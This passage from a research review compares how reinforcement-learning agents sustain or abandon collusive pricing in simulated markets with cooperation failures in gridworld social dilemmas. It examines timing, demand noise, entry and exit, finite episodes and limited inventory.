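Deep learners were more sensitive to timing. *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing* (Murthy and Pandey, 2026) used DDPG, an actor-critic method that can choose any price in a range. It used the same kind of price index as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). Murthy and Pandey estimate that the corresponding profit gain is about 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the price index. With random timing, each firm changed its price about once per unit of time, so a delay of 1 meant it saw a price roughly one change out of date.

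| Timing of price changes | Delay in seeing the rival's price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | None | 0.69 |
| Random | None | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Random | 1 | 0.28 |
| Random | 2 | 0.30 |

Random timing alone lowered the index by 48 percent. The simultaneous firms also changed their prices twice as often, which might explain some of the difference. But the index was still only 0.40 when firms with random timing changed prices just as often, so timing does seem to matter.

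The effect of delay is much less certain. The differences between 0.36, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.30 could easily be noise, because each figure in the table comes from five runs, with a spread of about 0.1 between runs. Murthy and Pandey also tested each delay only against simultaneous pricing. The lowest figure in their main comparison is 0.28, but a wider set of runs includes an index of 0.21, for firms that moved twice as often and saw prices with a delay of 2.

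When there was no delay, these firms could see the rival's current price, as could the Q-learners whose collusion survived random timing. Training length may explain the different results. The Q-learners each made a million price changes, while the deep learners made about 18,000, and Murthy and Pandey accept that longer training might lead to stable collusion. They also didn't force any price cuts, so it isn't clear that punishment kept prices high even when their firms set prices simultaneously.

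### A gridworld that hides nothing

If gridworld agents defect because they have poor information, they should cooperate when they can see everything. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, built a game that comes close to testing this. Two players start at opposite ends of a line of squares. In each of 16 steps, each player moves one square towards the other's end or one square back towards its own. A player already at its own end stays there if it moves back. For every square it has advanced, a player gains 1 point per step and the other loses 2.

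Each player earns nothing if both stay at home and loses 3 points per step if both advance three squares. Yet advancing raises a player's own reward whatever the other does, so the game has the same temptation to defect as the prisoner's dilemma.

Each player sees both positions at every step. The harm is immediate, and only the other player could have caused it. The positions also serve as a kind of memory, because a player away from its own end must have advanced at some point. An agent that looks only at the current positions could therefore stay at its own end while the other player is at the opposite end, and advance otherwise. Against such an agent, a player that kept advancing would earn 1 point on the first step, 0 on the second and −1 on the third, and would do worse after that.

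Independent PPO agents did not learn to cooperate. Neither did learners with a mediator that tried to maximize the players' total reward, nor learners with contracts that let them pay each other. The agents that did cooperate used a method by Zhu and colleagues in which both players propose their next moves and can bind themselves to the joint plan. These agents also take into account how their proposals affect the other player's decision, so they aren't independent learners.

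The PPO agents probably couldn't remember earlier moves, because they came from RLlib, a software library whose standard networks have no memory. An agent without memory can't tell whether a rival one square from home is advancing or retreating, which might make forgiveness harder to learn. But a player in Cleanup lacks much more information than this.

The 16-step limit is a bigger weakness. A player that knows it is on the last step can advance without fearing punishment. If both players will advance on the last step anyway, neither has a reason to hold back on the step before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Agents that see only the positions can't reason this way, because the positions don't show how many steps remain, so the simple rule could still deter them from advancing. But a defector near the end of an episode still goes unpunished, whereas the standard pricing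 game has no known last round.

The choice of algorithm also limits what we can conclude from the game. Deng and colleagues' PPO agents in the logit market and the plain policy gradient learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also knew what had happened in the last round, and neither learned to cooperate. So, at least for these methods, full information isn't enough to produce cooperation in either kind of game. Running tabular Q-learners in the 16-step game would be a useful next test, since its state is only a pair of positions and would easily fit in a table.

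Seeing the rival's price is therefore neither sufficient for cooperation nor necessary for high prices, which firms without any memory sometimes charge. Punishing a defection requires some evidence of it, but a market price that depends on both the rival's behaviour and chance can be enough. Poor information is a good explanation for why players in Cleanup don't retaliate effectively, but showing them the whole river probably wouldn't by itself make them clean it.

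## Do a repeating stage game and predictable payoffs explain it?

In the standard pricing game, a given pair of prices always earns the same profits, and nothing a firm does changes the market it will face next. In gridworlds, players can change the conditions they face next by using up apples or removing each other. In some gridworlds, the same actions can also earn different rewards. For example, apples regrow at random in Perolat and colleagues' orchard.

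Unpredictable payoffs can't be the whole explanation, because Gathering has very few. Apples and players return after fixed delays, so nearly all the randomness comes from the players' own exploration, but the learners still fought when apples were scarce. The pricing experiments are more useful here because they add noise to a game in which learners already keep prices high.

### Random demand

Noise should hurt cooperation because a fall in profit could come from bad luck or a rival's price cut. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) counts Green and Porter (1984) among the classic work on random demand. In their theory, firms that can't observe one another may have to start a price war whenever the market price falls far enough, even if nobody has cheated.

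Calvano and colleagues added noise by varying how attractive it was for customers to buy nothing. This took one of three equally likely values each round, and the firms set their prices without knowing which. If both firms charge 1.78, each normally earns 0.32. With the smaller shocks tested, each earns between 0.28 and 0.35, and with the larger ones between 0.25 and 0.36. The best price cut adds only about 0.03 in the round when it happens, so luck can easily hide the gain from cheating. Weak demand can also look like cheating by a rival, since under the larger shocks it leaves a firm with about the same profit as a normal round in which the rival has cut its price to 1.66.

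The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to 80 percent with the smaller shocks and to 70 percent with the larger ones. One reason for the modest decline is that the firms still saw each other's prices and didn't have to infer a cut from their profits. (Even firms that see only a noisy market price can keep much of their profit gain, as Calvano and co-authors found in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021).)

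The loss from setting off a price war is also large compared with the noise in a firm's estimates. At the learning rate used in these tests, the larger shocks should make a firm's estimate of the value of its usual price vary by about 0.06 around 6.2. In the market without shocks, a forced price cut cost the firm about 3 percent of its discounted profits, which would be 0.19 on a value of 6.2. The firm's estimates will therefore usually still rank cutting the price as the worse choice.

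Pricing algorithms also face a lot of noise even when demand is fixed. According to *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, the randomness in this literature typically comes from the algorithms' own exploration. A firm that charges 1.78 can earn from 0.14 to 0.41 depending on which allowed price its rival tries, a much wider range than the demand shocks produce. This noise fades as exploration ends, but the demand shocks continue.

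Some theory also supports this. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) shows that identical firms choosing quantities can reach near-full collusion even when they observe each other with a little noise. The result requires patient firms, a long enough memory and suitable learning parameters, so it doesn't show that collusion is likely.

### Firms that come and go

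Profits fell most when Calvano and colleagues let one firm, the outsider, enter and leave the market at random. In each round, the outsider had a 0.1 percent chance of entering or leaving, so it stayed in or out for 1,000 rounds on average. In a slower version, the chance was 0.01 percent and the average was 10,000 rounds. The other firms knew whether the outsider had been active in the previous round.

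The average profit gain dropped below 60 percent. Fewer than 10 percent of sessions ended in equilibrium at the prices actually charged, compared with about half in the standard market. Punishments were mild, and a sizable share of price cuts were profitable.

Calvano and colleagues attribute the lower profit gain to both the uncertainty and the larger Q-table, but the table may matter more. When the market alternates between two and three firms, each firm's table has about 54,000 cells, only slightly more than in a market with three permanent firms. With the same rate of exploration, the profit gain in that permanent market was 64 percent, so entry and exit may have lowered it by only a few more points. The number of firms also changed very slowly relative to a price war, which lasts perhaps 10 rounds.

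This test changes the stage game, but it doesn't reproduce what happens in Gathering. The outsider leaves by chance, and no firm can drive it out by cutting its price.

### Noisy demand and mistaken sellers

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied noise in a market where sellers don't know how demand responds to price. Each seller fits a straight line to its past prices and sales, calculates the price that would earn the most next round, and adds a small random amount to keep exploring. "Informed" sellers include their rivals' prices in the estimate, and "oblivious" sellers don't.

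In one of their two-seller markets, production costs nothing and a seller's average sales are

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

The competitive price is 1.56 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.08. Suppose both sellers happen to raise their prices by 0.1 at the same time. An oblivious seller loses 0.1 in sales because of its own price but gains 0.04 because of its rival's. It sees a loss of only 0.06, concludes that customers care less about price than they do, and charges more.

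If the rival's price rises by r on average whenever the seller's own price rises by 1, and the same holds the other way round, both sellers settle at

price = 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r)

This is the competitive price at r = 0 and the monopoly price at r = 1. Two sellers can therefore reach the monopoly price just by misreading demand in the same way.

In simulations where exploration faded, long-run average prices ranged from nearly competitive to nearly monopolistic. When both sellers reduced exploration at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price. When one seller explored much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi also prove that oblivious sellers reach competitive prices if they explore strongly enough and never stop, because independent random price changes push r towards zero. In their simulations, much weaker exploration than the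 proof requires was enough.

Constant exploration reduces profits. In a similar market where the rival's price matters more, two oblivious sellers had an average profit gain over 200 runs of −27 percent with large random price changes and −4 percent with smaller ones. Two informed sellers earned the competitive profit, which is a gain of zero.

Noise in demand therefore doesn't guarantee competition. Wu and Zeevi note that Cooper and co-authors (2015) had already found a similar spread of outcomes without noise, so the amount and timing of exploration seem to matter more. But these sellers only maximize next round's revenue, and none can learn that a price cut will start a price war. The result explains how mistaken high prices arise and disappear, but it explains little about the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed.

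### When defection changes the game

After a price war, firms in the standard market can earn their old profits again as soon as they return to their old prices. In one session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, the firms took 6 rounds on average to return from a given state, and never more than 18. It didn't matter whether one firm or both had changed their prices.

In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, a patch that players have picked bare stays bare for the rest of the episode, so they can't go back to sharing it even if they forgive each other. The rules thus impose a kind of grim trigger, which punishes players even if they stripped the patch by accident.

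In theory, though, permanent damage could encourage restraint. If any defection ends the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 4, 1 and 0, a player whose partner always cooperates can earn 3/(1−γ) by cooperating or 4 by defecting. The player therefore has no reason to defect when γ is at least 1/4. Under an ordinary grim trigger, the threshold was 1/3.

This helps only if the partner cooperates. If the partner is about to defect and end the game anyway, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Gridworld learners start out among players that pick every apple they find, so they learn early that an apple left on the tree often goes to someone else. Permanent damage then gives them a reason to pick apples first.

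In Gathering, the damage is temporary, but the attacker has the apples to itself until its victim returns. By contrast, a firm that cuts its price gets only one round of extra profit before its rival can respond.

### Patience makes firms cooperate and players attack

This difference can explain why more patient firms colluded more over most of the range of γ, while more patient players in Gathering attacked more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that hitting a rival brings a reward only later, through more chances to collect apples undisturbed.

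The earlier example, with one apple every 4 steps, 10 steps spent aiming and a 40-step removal, shows the size of the effect. Once the attacker discounts later apples, the attack pays if

γ¹⁰ (1 − γ⁴⁰) > 1 − γ¹⁰

The left side is proportional to the discounted value of the extra apples, and the right side to the discounted value of the apples given up while aiming. The attack yields a net gain when γ is above about 0.94. After discounting, it loses 0.4 of an apple at γ = 0.9 and gains 2.5 apples at Leibo and colleagues' default of 0.99. A price cut has the opposite timing, with the gain first and the loss afterwards.

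Where apples were very abundant, even the most patient players didn't learn to attack. This fits the same explanation, because attacking there brings no extra apples later.

More patient learners also defected more in Wolfpack. This is harder to explain, because waiting for a partner brings a later reward, so more patient learners should have been more willing to wait. Leibo and colleagues offer the delayed-reward explanation only for Gathering.

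Patience may also have made learning harder. Calvano and colleagues found that profits in their market fell as γ got very close to 1, which they describe as a well-known failure of Q-learning. Agents that learn poorly would tend to miss the harder skill, which is hunting together in Wolfpack and attacking in Gathering. They would therefore hunt alone more often in Wolfpack but attack less often in Gathering, so the delayed reward remains the better explanation for Gathering.

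### Selling a limited stock before a deadline

*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) is the most direct attempt to combine the two kinds of game. It changes the logit market into something like the sale of airline tickets. Two sellers each start with 8,800 tickets and have 20 rounds to sell them, with 1,000 potential customers in each round. If one seller runs out, customers can only buy from the other or buy nothing. After round 20, both sellers start again with a full stock.

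The state therefore changes with every sale. Each seller sees both of last round's prices, both remaining stocks and the current round. The limited stock also raises the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.69, because sellers that can't serve many more customers gain less by undercutting. The monopoly price stays at 1.93.

Friedrich and colleagues measured collusion by computing each seller's profit gain over an episode and combining the two:

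collusion index = [ (√Δ₁ + √Δ₂) / 2 ]²

This index is lower when one seller gets most of the benefit. If both have a profit gain of 0.1, it is 0.1. If one has 0.2 and the other has nothing, it is only 0.05, although the average gain is the same. (For a negative profit gain, they take the root of its size and keep the minus sign.)

They trained 100 pairs of deep Q-networks for 50,000 episodes and 100 pairs of PPO agents for 1,000 episodes. The two sellers in a pair had separate networks. Both kinds of learner first moved towards competitive prices and then gradually raised their prices, as Q-learners do in the standard market. By the end of training, the index was 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for the deep Q-networks.

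An index of 0.43 means only about 5 percent more profit than under competition, because a seller earns roughly 11 percent more per episode at the monopoly price than at the competitive one. Even so, PPO reached the higher index in a game that changes every round, whereas Deng and colleagues' PPO agents priced competitively in the repeating version of the same market. So PPO doesn't need a repeating stage game to learn high prices.

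The deep Q-networks learned to raise their prices together during an episode and cut them near the end. The PPO agents learned to begin each episode with high prices and then slowly undercut each other.

To test whether sellers punish price cuts, Friedrich and colleagues forced one of two deep Q-networks to cut its price in round 1 or round 9. The other seller responded with only a small cut, and both soon returned to their usual prices. Over the episode, the seller forced to cut broke even and the other lost about 0.2 percent. In the standard market, a similar cut cost the firm that made it about 3 percent of its discounted profits. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that rewards and punishments hold the prices up, but a punishment that only cancels the gain is a weak deterrent. Their more detailed maps of how sellers respond to each state are averages over 100 pairs, so they may hide pairs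 that don't punish at all.

Smaller stocks led to more competitive behaviour. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the stock limit, deep Q-networks colluded more strongly, charging high prices from the first round of each episode and reacting more sharply to a forced price cut. The 20-round deadline was still in place, so the stock limit must explain some of the weaker collusion in the main experiment.

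A larger store of past experience also helped the deep Q-networks collude. It made Leibo and colleagues' learners defect less in both Gathering and Wolfpack, so this effect doesn't seem to depend on whether the stage game repeats.

### Why cooperation survives a known last round

In theory, the deadline alone should have prevented collusion, for the same reason as in Zhu and colleagues' 16-step game. Nobody can punish a price cut in round 20, so both sellers should compete then. That removes the reason to hold back in round 19, and so on back to round 1. Friedrich and colleagues use this argument, called backward induction, to conclude that competition throughout the episode is the only equilibrium.

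A learner has to discover this reasoning one step at a time. It can learn fairly easily that the rival can't respond to a price cut in the last round. But cutting in round 19 becomes safe only once the rival has learned to compete in round 20 regardless of what happened in round 19. Until then, the rival may still respond to an early cut, and keeping the price high can be the better choice. Friedrich and colleagues think that random exploration is unlikely to uncover every step. Their deep Q-networks cut prices late in the game, which suggests that they had learned this reasoning only for the last few rounds.

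Longer episodes led to more collusion, which fits this account because they leave more rounds in which a punishment can work. Friedrich and colleagues also hid parts of the state to test whether the learners used the information that backward induction needs.

| What each seller sees | Index for PPO | Index for deep Q-networks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Everything except the rival's stock | 0.41 | 0.21 |
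| Everything except the current round | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Hiding the current round lowered the index slightly, whereas an increase would be expected if knowing the deadline were what limited collusion. The test isn't perfect, because a seller can still guess the time from how many tickets remain.

A finite episode is an unlikely reason for defection in gridworlds. Zhu and colleagues' independent PPO agents failed to cooperate in a 16-step game, but PPO agents in the ticket market kept their prices above the competitive level even though they had only 20 rounds and knew exactly how many were left.

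PPO did compete in one version of the ticket market, where each update used data from a very large number of parallel episodes. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the variety of episodes keeps an agent from identifying its rival's policy well enough to adapt to it. The opposite also seems possible, since averaging over many episodes should give an agent a more accurate estimate of what is most profitable against its rival's current policy, which early in training is to undercut. In the prisoner's dilemma, Barfuss and Meylahn's learners cooperated less when they had perfect information about their rival than when they had to estimate from experience.

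### Who gains from the change?

The ticket market shows that learners can keep prices high while the state changes, but a price cut there changes the state in an unusual way, by using up the defector's own stock. Suppose one seller always charges the monopoly price of 1.93 and the other always undercuts it at 1.69. The undercutter sells about 590 tickets a round and runs out in round 15. Its rival, with plenty of tickets left, is then the only seller for the last five rounds.

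The change of state rewards attacks in Gathering, where the defector removes its rival, but discourages heavy undercutting in the ticket market, where a firm that cuts its price too far removes itself. Friedrich and colleagues' result therefore can't show that pricing algorithms would stay cooperative if a price cut could drive a rival out. One could test whether they would by making a firm leave the standard market for 40 rounds whenever its sales fall below some level. If Q-learners then began to undercut each other, and did so more when they were more patient, the ability to remove a rival would explain much of the fighting in Gathering.

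It would explain less about the other gridworlds. Hughes and colleagues replaced removal with a fine, and their plain learners still failed in Harvest and Cleanup. Players in both games can still damage a shared resource. Zhu and colleagues' line of squares has no resource to exhaust and no way to remove a player, but PPO agents defected there too. Plain policy gradient learners defect even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the stage game never changes and the payoffs contain no noise.
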